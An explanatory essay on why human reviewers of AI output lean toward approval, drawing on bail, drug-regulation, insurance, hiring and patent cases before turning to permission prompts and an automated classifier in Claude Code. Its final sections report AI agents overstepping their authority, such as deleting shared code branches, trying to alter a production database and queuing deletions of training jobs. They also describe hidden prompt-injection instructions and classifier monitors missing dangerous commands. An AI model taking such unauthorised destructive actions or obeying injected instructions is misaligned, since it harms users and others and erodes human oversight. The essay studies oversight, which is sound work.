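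Requiring several people to sign can leave each of them with little responsibility. In the earlier numerical example, the reviewer lost 4 on average from a wrong approval and 1 from a denial, so the reviewer denied requests with more than a 25% chance of harm. If three managers must sign and would share the blame equally, each expects to lose only 4/3 from a wrong approval, but a manager who refuses still bears the full loss of 1 from friction. Each manager therefore refuses only when the chance of harm is above 75%. With five managers, each expects to lose only 4/5 from a wrong approval, which is less than the loss from refusing, so nobody ever refuses.

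Blame may not divide neatly among signers. If each signer expected the full blame, an extra signer would be a safeguard, because any one of them could stop the item. An AI's recommendation can work like another signature. Albright used this idea to explain why Kentucky judges released more defendants once the algorithm came with a recommendation.

### Learning from one kind of decision

Reviewers often see the outcome of only one of their two possible decisions. A judge who releases a defendant may later hear that the defendant committed a crime or missed court, but a judge who detains the defendant doesn't learn what would have happened after release. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025), which studies bail decisions in New York City, records no misconduct for detained defendants because they have no opportunity for it.

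*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) uses records of 47,141 released defendants, 29.8% of whom broke the terms of their release. Even a dataset this large can't provide a matching figure for detained defendants, who had no chance to break such terms. They might have been much more dangerous, or the judges might have misjudged many of them, and the judges can't learn which from their own experience.

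One-sided feedback can make a reviewer too strict even if the reviewer doesn't fear blame. Suppose a reviewer should deny requests with more than a 1% chance of harm, and believes that a type of command does damage 10% of the time when the true rate is 0.5%. The reviewer denies every such command, never sees one run safely, and so keeps the false belief. A reviewer who made the opposite mistake would approve the commands, see the damage and have a chance to learn from it.

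That chance depends on whether the damage can be traced. If the chance of tracing is 2%, a reviewer who approves 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, will learn of 0.2 harmful approvals on average. Most such reviewers would hear of no harm and could reasonably conclude that their approvals were safe. They would also hear complaints about their denials, from which they could learn that a denial was unwelcome but not whether it was wrong.

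Comparing reviewers is a partial solution. If a lenient judge releases the kind of defendant a strict judge would have detained, the outcome is evidence about the strict judge's decisions. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies* uses differences among judges to study what would happen if the strictest 90% of New York judges matched the release rate of the most lenient 10%. These comparisons work only if judges receive similar cases, and they reveal little about defendants whom even the most lenient judges detain.

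### Drug regulators and the cost of being late

The second premise of the argument from incentives was that the harm of a wrong approval reaches the reviewer late, in part or never. Drug regulators, however, may be blamed more for wrong approvals than for wrong rejections. A patient injured by an approved drug knows which drug it was, and newspapers can report which agency approved it. When a patient dies after the agency rejects a drug, there is usually no evidence that the drug would have helped. Critics have therefore long accused regulators of leaning toward rejection.

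The accusation is plausible but hard to prove, since rejected drugs leave little evidence of the good they might have done. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, note that a rejection often just sends work back to the company and carries much less reputational risk for the FDA. They add that critics from the 1970s to the 1990s complained mainly that the agency was slow, not that it rejected too many drugs.

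The FDA's rising approval rate doesn't show whether the agency was too strict in the past or has become too lenient since, because companies could also have learned to submit better applications. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency physicians, reports that the agency approved 60% of the drugs it reviewed in the early 1990s and 80% by 2000. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that over half of the products approved between 1980 and 2022 had used a special designation or an expedited pathway.

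A law passed in 1992 shows what happens when delay also becomes costly. Drug companies began to pay fees toward their reviews, and in return the FDA had to finish nine out of ten reviews by a deadline or risk losing tens of millions of dollars. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later 10, for most others. Anyone could count the missed deadlines, but Carpenter and colleagues argue that the damage a poor decision does to the agency's reputation is hard to measure and may take years to appear, if it appears at all.

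Approvals soon bunched up before the deadlines. Among priority drugs still awaiting approval, the approval rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before the law. Among 337 drugs submitted from 1993 onwards, Carpenter and colleagues found that those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a new boxed warning, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times.

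A 2008 study by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported the same pattern, and the FDA immediately disputed it. According to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, the agency's own statistics showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers rechecked their figures and stood by them. Withdrawals are rare, so estimates of how much the deadline raises them will be imprecise. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and so end up near the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues allowed for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

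Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, made a different objection, that the agency could always deny approval if it doubted a drug's safety. This matters for the argument from incentives because a rejection would also have met the deadline. If the FDA had cared only about the deadline and its reputation, it might have rejected more of the doubtful drugs. But companies and patient groups wanted approvals, and they would have complained if the FDA had rejected a drug they were waiting for.

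The rush may also have harmed patients without changing whether the FDA approved a drug. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers had less time at the end to work out warnings and plans for managing risks. Someone reviewing an AI system under a launch deadline could similarly be right to approve it but fail to set adequate limits on its use.

### Judges and defendants who reoffend

Judges are easier to blame for a release than for a detention. *Race, Prediction, and Pretrial Detention* estimates that police rearrest about one in 50 released defendants for a violent felony, and people can trace each of those arrests to a judge's decision. A detained defendant can complain, usually with a lawyer's help, but nobody can investigate whether they would have behaved well if released. Prendergast's model therefore doesn't predict that judges will give in to these complaints, because it assumes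 that an investigation can reveal the truth.

The clearest evidence that judges detain too many people comes from a *Texas Law Review* study summarised by the advocacy group Right on Crime. The study concluded that courts could release 25% more defendants while reducing both violent crime and total crime before trial. If that is right, caution is only part of the problem, because moving the threshold to release more people would not normally reduce crime. Judges would also have to detain some of the dangerous defendants they now release, which requires better sensitivity. The estimate depends on predicting how detained defendants would have behaved, and judges may know things about them that the records leave out.

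Bail reforms provide a more direct test because courts actually release more people. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Bail Reform and Crime* (2023) concludes that crime did not rise markedly just after such reforms. It argues that any slight increase must be weighed against the harm that jail does to defendants, who may lose their jobs, homes or custody of their children and are more likely to be convicted. Critics of the reform in Cook County, Illinois, reply that officials there understated the crimes of released defendants. Releasing more people tends to increase the total number of those crimes, so a rise alone does not show that the old threshold was right. The evidence suggests that many courts detained more people than necessary, but it doesn't establish that they did so for fear of blame.

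### Doctors who sign an insurer's denials

Health insurance is a harder case for the argument. If an insurer's software marks claims for denial and a doctor signs each denial within seconds, the doctor is approving the AI's work but denying the patient's claim. If patients complain about wrong denials, as clients do in Prendergast's model, we would expect the doctor to favor the patient and overrule the software too often.

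That prediction fails if few patients appeal. Suppose the software marks 1,000 claims and is wrong about 100 of them, but only two of those 100 patients appeal. Spending ten minutes on each file would take the doctor about 167 hours and prevent at most two complaints. Patients might fail to appeal because they are ill or can't tell whether the denial was correct, whereas the client in Prendergast's model always knows. A wrong denial that nobody appeals has about as little consequence for the doctor as a wrong approval that nobody traces.

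When some people are less able to appeal than others, reviewers may neglect their cases more. For *Squeaky Wheels and Inequality in Bureaucratic Service Provision* (2022), Slough had callers ask local officials across Colombia about two anti-poverty programmes. Officials gave substantially less information to callers who seemed lower-class than to those who seemed lower-middle-class, but the gap disappeared for tasks that politicians were unlikely to check. Slough argues that officials served the people they expected to complain. An insurer that behaved the same way would examine the claims of patients who were likely to appeal and let the software deny the rest.

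The doctor's situation also differs from the official's in that a wrongly denied claim harms the patient but saves the insurer money. The insurer may therefore be content with doctors who sign quickly. If so, it would be false that reviewers approve more than their organisation wants, as the argument from incentives holds, even though careless approvals harm patients. Making the doctor's incentives match the insurer's would not help these patients. They would need appeals that were easy enough to use, or an outside regulator who made wrong denials expensive for the insurer.

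### Predicting which way a reviewer will lean

These cases suggest a more general version of the second premise. Let A be what a wrong approval costs the reviewer on average, after allowing for delay and the chance that nobody traces it, and let B be the same for a wrong denial. If correct decisions cost nothing, the reviewer denies when:

p > B / (A + B)

If wrong approvals and wrong denials do equal damage to the public, a regulator should deny when the chance that approval would be a mistake exceeds 50%. But if the regulator would take equal blame for either mistake, and half of the wrong approvals come to light but only one in 20 of the wrong denials, a regulator minimizing expected blame would deny above 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. If those chances of coming to light were swapped and nothing else changed, the threshold would rise to 91%.

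For a mistake to count in A or B, somebody has to notice the loss, show that the decision was wrong, and connect it to the reviewer. A detained defendant notices the loss but can't prove the mistake, and an overcharged household may never notice. A social media user whose post a moderator removes can at least appeal. Reviewers lean away from whichever error people can see and trace to them, whether that means approving or denying.

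## Why checking pays less as the AI gets better

The formula for the reviewer's threshold treats the probability of harm as known, but a reviewer has to work it out by reading the code, opening the file or studying the scan. This takes effort whether they then approve or deny. Even a reviewer whose denials drew no complaints might therefore approve requests unread.

### What a check has to earn

Suppose the AI gets a share ε (epsilon) of items wrong. Checking an item costs the reviewer c in time and attention, and if the item contains an error, the check catches it with probability k. The reviewer earns R for every item that ends up correct. A check raises the chance of a correct result by εk, because it helps only when the AI has made an error and the reviewer spots it. Checking is therefore worthwhile for the reviewer only if:

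R > c / (εk)

If R is lower, the reviewer earns the most by approving everything without reading it, since the AI is usually right. If the employer instead punished wrong approvals and ignored wrong denials, a reviewer who didn't want to read would deny everything.

The table assumes a check costs 10 cents of effort and catches 80% of errors. Its last column gives the average damage a check prevents if every error that gets through costs the firm $1,000.

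| AI error rate | Pay needed per correct item | Damage prevented per check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.25 | $80 |
| 1% | $12.50 | $8 |
| 0.1% | $125 | $0.80 |

The check prevents more than 10 cents of damage in every row, so it is always worth making. But at a 1% error rate, the firm would have to pay $12.50 to prevent $8 of damage. Most of that money is wasted because the reviewer collects R for every correct item, including the great majority that the AI would have got right anyway.

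Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, firms might respond by limiting or delaying their use of advanced AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

The firm in the table could have reason to prefer a less reliable AI. With an error rate of 2.5%, it pays $5 an item for checking and loses another $5 to errors that the reviewer misses, for a total of $10. If the error rate falls to 1.25%, checking costs $10 and missed errors cost $2.50, so the total rises to $12.50. The firm would lose the same $12.50 if it stopped checking altogether. The total falls below the original $10 only if the error rate drops below 1% and the firm stops checking.

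Firms can lessen the paradox by choosing an AI that fails predictably. If an AI gets 1% of items wrong and all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the work, the error rate there is 10%. A reviewer would then need $1.25 instead of $12.50 to check those items and could skip the rest. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon also recommends making inspection faster or easier, which lowers c. But if errors become ten times rarer, c must fall to a tenth of its previous level to keep the required pay the same.

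### The limits of paying for accuracy

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that many cleverer pay schemes fail to solve this problem. In their model, a worker can choose any level of effort between none and full. More effort catches more of the AI's errors, but each extra bit burdens the worker at least as much as the last and raises the catch rate by no more than the last did. The employer can't see the effort, only whether the results are correct.

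Their first theorem covers pay that rises in a straight line with the number of correct results, for a worker who doesn't mind risk. To sustain any given minimum of effort, the average pay per item must be at least:

C / ε

C is a constant that depends on the effort the employer wants. The theorem also applies if the employer verifies a random sample and pays only for the correct items in it, because average pay still rises linearly with accuracy.

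Another theorem covers every scheme that depends on accuracy alone and never pays less for more correct results, including bonuses for reaching a target and payments for agreeing with other workers. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the lower bound is C log(1/ε), with a different constant. This bound is much weaker, because when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/ε grows a hundredfold while log(1/ε) only triples. Still, the required pay grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. The bound rises faster for workers who dislike risk, and neither bound includes what the employer spends on verifying results.

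Both results assume that pay never drops below zero. If an employer could fine the reviewer $125 for each error that got through, then at a 0.1% error rate a check would save the reviewer 10 cents in expected fines, just enough to make up for the effort. A fixed payment of 12.5 cents an item would cover the effort and the remaining fines. The paradox arises because someone who earns cents per item can't pay a $125 fine. Salaried staff have more to lose, such as a promotion or their job, so the theorems fit online piecework better than work in a hospital or a bank.

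The proof of the logarithmic bound also assumes that a single pay rule must keep people working at every error rate. An employer who knows the current rate can pay much less. Suppose the AI makes one error per 1,000 items on average, and the employer pays $230 for each batch of 1,000 found to have no errors. Checking the whole batch takes $100 worth of effort and raises the reviewer's chance of the bonus from 37% to 82%, which is worth about $104. The employer then pays an average of about 19 cents per item in bonuses, instead of $125 per item.

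But if the AI became ten times more accurate, the same bonus would make checking worth only about $17 a batch, and the reviewer would stop. The employer could move to batches of 10,000, but it would have to find out whether every item in them was correct, which is roughly the reviewer's job. A careful reviewer would also lose the bonus on 18% of batches through bad luck. Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers to find planted errors instead, since the employer decides how common those are.

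The theorems also assume that the worker knows the AI's error rate. Real reviewers act on what they believe the rate to be, and *The Scaling Paradox* studies how such beliefs affect whether a better AI leads to better results from the AI and reviewer together. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1% and the reviewer hasn't noticed, $1.25 an item is still enough to keep them checking. A reviewer who overestimates the AI would stop checking too early.

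Firms can also lose effort they were already getting. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a model by Lu and Tomlin in which managers put less work into their own forecasts once the firm gives them a prediction machine. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, argue that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. In their model, careful work always succeeds and passable work succeeds with probability q. To make careful work worthwhile, the wage for success must be at least the difference in effort between the two, divided by 1 − q.

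Suppose careful work costs a worker 10 and always succeeds, while passable work costs 6 and succeeds 80% of the time. The firm must pay at least 20 per success to get careful work. If AI cuts the costs to 9 and 2, the firm must pay at least 35, even though both kinds of work have become easier. It may instead accept passable work at a lower wage, and Fahn and colleagues show that this can leave both the worker and the firm worse off than before AI.

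### Accepting advice worse than one's own judgment

Some reviewers can't simply verify the AI's answer and have to work out their own. Holstein and colleagues model a person who can either accept the AI's answer or solve the task alone. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving takes effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P(AI) and the person with probability P(H), a rational person accepts the AI's answer when:

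P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

If a correct answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one earns nothing, and solving the problem takes effort worth 2 cents, that effort is equivalent to 20 percentage points of accuracy. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone should then accept answers from an AI that is right 65% of the time, even if they don't overtrust the AI or misjudge their own ability.

Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, but whether it is a mistake depends on what a correct answer is worth. Solving the task would raise accuracy by 15 percentage points. If no one values a correct answer at more than 10 cents, that gain is worth at most 1.5 cents, which doesn't justify 2 cents of effort. If a correct answer is worth $1 to the employer, the gain is worth 15 cents, and the employer would want the person to do the work. As with friction, the problem is that the reviewer has less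 at stake than the organisation.

A bonus for correct answers that people reach alone can remove the lean toward approval. In the model, the right bonus is λ / P(H), or 2.5 cents in this example. The image experiment split 180 people equally into three groups, two with such bonuses and one with flat pay. Everyone had five minutes for 30 images and could earn at most £1.80.

- Flat pay gave 6p for each correct answer.
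- The fixed bonus gave 3p for each correct answer and another 3p if the person had chosen to solve the image.
- The targeted bonus also gave 3p for each correct answer, but added 6p for solving only on the half of the images where the AI had low confidence.

| Result | Flat pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
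| Accuracy on images where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy on images where the AI tends to beat people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Solved the image but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images finished, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Participants in the targeted group responded to the bonus image by image, accepting the AI's answer on 10.1% of the images that carried one and 45.2% of those that didn't. They also reported more mental strain than the flat-pay group. Some participants chose "solve" only for the bonus, but not every answer that matched the AI's was a trick. Someone who solves an image honestly will often agree with the AI, so people who solve more images will agree with it more often.

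The fall in acceptance is too large to be due to chance, but it is probably smaller than the table shows, because the analysis gave extra weight to participants who almost always or almost never accepted the AI's answer. The targeted group's acceptance rates for the three types of image average about 33%, well above the overall rate of 19.9%.

The differences in accuracy are much less certain. The overall gaps are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is normally too small to distinguish from chance with 60 people per group. Holstein and colleagues report them as highly significant, apparently because their weighting has the same effect as adding participants. Even the gain from 49.9% to 57.3%, which they consider their most important result, would be uncertain under an ordinary test. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that a well-aimed bonus improves the answers.

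The AI was also right on only about half of the chosen images, so people put in too little effort even when errors were common. The experiment can't show whether they would try less hard with a better AI.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

An earlier experiment, reported in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, did vary the quality of the AI. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications by the applicants' mathematical ability, which a separate test had measured. Some recruiters worked alone, and others received recommendations from an AI whose quality they knew. Those with the better of two imperfect AIs spent less time on each application and were less accurate than those with the worse one. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

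Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which a recruiter who investigates an applicant always decides correctly. Suppose investigating costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth. If the AI leaves a 15% chance of error on every applicant, the recruiter investigates them all and makes no mistakes. If a better AI leaves only a 5% chance, the recruiter investigates nobody and gets 5% of the decisions wrong.

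Recruiters were only slightly less accurate with the better AI than with the worse one. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. Alone, the worse AI was right about 75% of the time and the better one about 85%. Recruiters with the better AI may have put in less effort, but they still overruled it often enough to be about ten points less accurate than if they had accepted every recommendation.

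Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The two groups read nearly identical descriptions of their AI, with "very well" in one and "well" in the other for how it had performed, so it is hard to tell what changed their behaviour. Collins is more confident in the findings on time and effort, which also matter most for the checking formula. Those findings support the idea that people work less when they expect the AI to be right, but they give firms little reason to buy a worse AI.

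People do not always defer to a strong AI. Wharton Human AI Research describes a study by Alex Moehring and collaborators in which an AI outperformed about three-quarters of radiologists, yet radiologists who could use it did no better on average than those who couldn't. They gave its predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also didn't account for often having the same information as the AI, which made its agreement weaker evidence than they thought.

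### Patent examiners with less time

Patent examination provides evidence from a real workplace, though without AI. To reject an application, an examiner has to find a legal ground, usually by searching for earlier inventions that resemble it. If the examiner runs out of time before finding one, the application should pass. Rejection therefore takes more work than approval, which is the kind of burden described in the first premise of the argument from incentives.

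At the US Patent and Trademark Office, a promotion typically cuts the time an examiner has for each application by 10 to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through such promotions. After promotion, the examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. Because the study compares examiners with their own earlier decisions, differences between lenient and strict examiners can't explain the result. However, promotion could also change other things, such as an examiner's confidence or the kind of application they receive.

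The data covered 1.4 million patent applications, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Examiners at a senior grade had a 29% higher grant rate than those at a junior grade. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

The extra patents granted by experienced examiners seemed to involve more mistakes, according to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work. The evidence came from later challenges in the United States and foreign patent offices' decisions on the same inventions. This suggests that the higher grant rate was not just a result of examiners rejecting fewer good applications. Appeals against rejections did not become more likely. Time pressure therefore seems to have caused wrong approvals without a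 matching rise in wrong denials. Frakes and Wasserman put the cost of more thorough examination at $660 million a year, and the savings on patent applications and lawsuits at over $900 million.

In the checking formula, time pressure raises c, because every hour an examiner spends on one application has to come from another. AI could have the same effect by increasing the number of items to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) notes that applications to the Japan Patent Office reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and that the trade press attributed the surge to AI-assisted drafting. More reviewers would help only for a while. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers gives them 2.6 more years before they fall behind.

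### Missing errors because they are rare

Even a reviewer who works hard might miss a larger share of the AI's errors as they become rarer. Naito notes that when errors are rare, reviewers both check less and miss a disproportionate share of them. The blood-cell experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed suggested that rarity itself makes reviewers miss more, but the student participants had little reason to try hard, so low effort may have contributed.

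Even a reviewer who checks everything for free may have good reason to let rare errors through. Suppose the reviewer has a sensitivity (d′) of 2, as in the earlier example, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting wrong approvals and wrong denials equally. The best criterion depends on how common errors are:

| AI error rate | Share of errors the reviewer misses |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16% |
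| 10% | 54% |
| 1% | 90% |

When errors are rare, most items that look suspicious are sound, so the reviewer makes fewer mistakes overall by demanding stronger evidence before denying one. But the reviewer then catches a smaller share of the errors, so the checking formula, which assumes a fixed catch rate of 80%, underestimates the required pay. If the catch rate fell to 40% at a 1% error rate, the required pay would double from $12.50 to $25.

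Low effort and rare errors call for different remedies. Higher pay for accuracy should make an unmotivated reviewer spend longer on each item and catch more errors. It would not help the reviewer in the table, who already checks everything and has chosen the criterion that gives the highest accuracy. That reviewer would need a reason to treat a missed error as worse than a wrong denial. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping errors rare, raising the pay for some reviewers, and recording how long they spend on each item and how many errors they catch.

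Showing reviewers more errors might help with either problem, because it makes each check more likely to find something and makes errors seem less unusual. Performance on the medical labelling platform improved after Epping and colleagues added cancerous practice images. That improvement could have come from greater effort, a changed criterion or both.

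## Permission prompts in AI coding tools

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs code on a developer's computer. In manual mode it asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The developer sees the pending command and can allow it, refuse it or tell the program to stop asking about commands of that kind.

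*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that permission prompts usually show the command rather than its effect on the developer's files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes prompts in ChatGPT Actions and Manus that ask for permission with no context. Even a prompt that shows the exact command can omit information the user needs. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

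### What a refusal costs and who bears the harm

Allowing or refusing a command takes one keypress. After an approval the agent carries on, but after a refusal the developer may have to explain the problem, answer another prompt or do the step by hand. In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 38% said they work without one when correcting it would take more effort than the task itself (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

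Suppose a refusal takes the developer two minutes, and a bad command would destroy a day (480 minutes) of the developer's own work. The developer would notice at once, so q and δ in the reviewer's formula are both 1, and the threshold for denial is 2/480, or about 0.4%. Now suppose a bad command would leak customers' data instead, and the developer would lose a day to the investigation if the leak were traced. If only one leak in 100 is traced, the threshold rises to 2/4.8, or about 42%.

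Reading the command also takes time. Volunteers in the study with the invoice example took a median of 16 seconds to decide on a conventional prompt. If reading catches 80% of destructive commands and one command in 1,000 would destroy a day's work, reading saves an average of 23 seconds per command, which is barely worth the 16 seconds it takes. If only one in 10,000 would, reading saves 2.3 seconds, much less than it takes.

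Many of the worst commands damage things that belong to other people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents inside the company in which Claude deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and tried to alter a production database. In another case, Claude tried to end processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of chips.

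Developers don't necessarily take less care when a mistake would harm others. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Anthropic customers who let an automated check approve most commands. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, goes back to checking each action by hand when working on production systems, because "you're still responsible for what happens." However, Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, and Wu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their survey. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven kinds of action. They may have relied on other safeguards.

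### Approving prompts and switching them off

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic reported in August 2026, compares with 93% in March. Many users also avoid the prompts altogether:

- By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking.
- 5% allowed any shell command outright, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything.
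- 62% had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

The 97% approval rate leaves out actions taken while a developer has prompts switched off. Every one of those actions goes ahead, so the share of all the agent's actions that go ahead is higher than 97%.

Switching prompts off shows that people dislike being asked, not that they dislike refusing. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster, which would be true whether the developer approved or refused. Some users may also have moved the agent somewhere it can do little damage. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

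Users seem to find it much easier to reject a plan than an individual permission request. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Incentives can explain this gap. Rejecting a plan loses little work, because the agent hasn't started, and the developer gets a better plan in return. The developer also has more reason to catch a bad plan, which would waste their own time, than a bad command, which may harm someone else.

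But plans are easier to understand than commands, and they probably contain more mistakes. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. If agents misread tasks much more often than they run destructive commands, even a perfectly careful developer would reject more plans than commands.

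Clearer content can make a large difference by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
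| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half, even though the volunteers had nothing at stake with any of the prompts. But the clearest prompt took twice as long as the shortest, an extra 17 seconds. The volunteers had good reason to spend that time because half the requests they saw were bad, but a developer who sees one bad request in several thousand may not have good reason to do the same.

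### One dangerous command per session

To test human review under controlled conditions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, a second AI model that reviews actions in the user's place.

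| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. If each command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

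The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Habituation explains this decline better than incentives do, since the testers had no more to gain from approving late in the session than at the start. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. The later figure includes only testers who reached 50 prompts, and those who clicked quickly may have done so more often.

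Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, before it could have dulled their attention much. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work. A third of the developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. That can be reasonable if the agent has proved reliable, and nearly a third gave this as a reason for watching it less closely.

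The testers were close to an extreme case of the reviewer's formula. They didn't own the code and had nothing to lose from a bad command, so h was near zero, while a refusal could slow down their task. The formula predicts that they would refuse almost nothing unless conscience or knowing they were being evaluated made them careful. The result fits this prediction, but Anthropic didn't run the same test on people who had something to lose, so we can't tell how much the testers' lack of a stake mattered. Developers might protect their own projects much better.

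Most testers may also never have noticed the danger. Suppose 11% of them read the command and refused it, while the rest refused 3% of prompts without reading them, which is the rejection rate in ordinary use. Together they would stop almost 14% of the dangerous commands, about what the study found. If so, making refusals less trouble would achieve little, because the testers would still need a reason to read the commands.

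In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or refuse each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Participants blocked 59.6% of the seven actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, a much larger share than Anthropic's testers caught. Higher stakes can't explain the difference, because no real accounts or data were at risk. Plain-language prompts, frequent unwanted actions and a session too short for much habituation may explain it.

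Yan's average covers very different actions. Participants refused about 79% of requests to post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of requests to phone the airport and confirm a flight. Many presumably thought the call was helpful, even though the user hadn't asked for it. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's study should have been easier to recognise as wrong, at least for professionals who read them.

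### Doubts about the comparison with the classifier

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the comparison in its announcement that auto mode would become the default on most plans. Fewer interruptions make the product more useful. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

The day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he accepted the case against constantly asking users for approval, because "confirmation fatigue is real". But he pointed out that the classifier had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader security claims. He was particularly worried about instructions that attackers hide in material an agent reads. For example, a harmless-looking instruction to fetch some files before running a test could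 install a malicious package that steals the user's data.

Anthropic's own earlier results, reported in March, were worse. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action by hand.

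Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because auto mode did not monitor some file edits. In one set of dangerous tasks in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), auto mode blocked the harmful command only 3.9% of the time. Anthropic's 89% applies to plainly dangerous commands, and a classifier that catches those may still miss subtler ones.

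These objections cast doubt on how good the classifier is, but they don't improve the testers' result. That result has a more serious gap, because Anthropic didn't publish how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without that figure, nobody can separate the testers' sensitivity from their criterion.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real work, where developers did have something to lose. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to sharing their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

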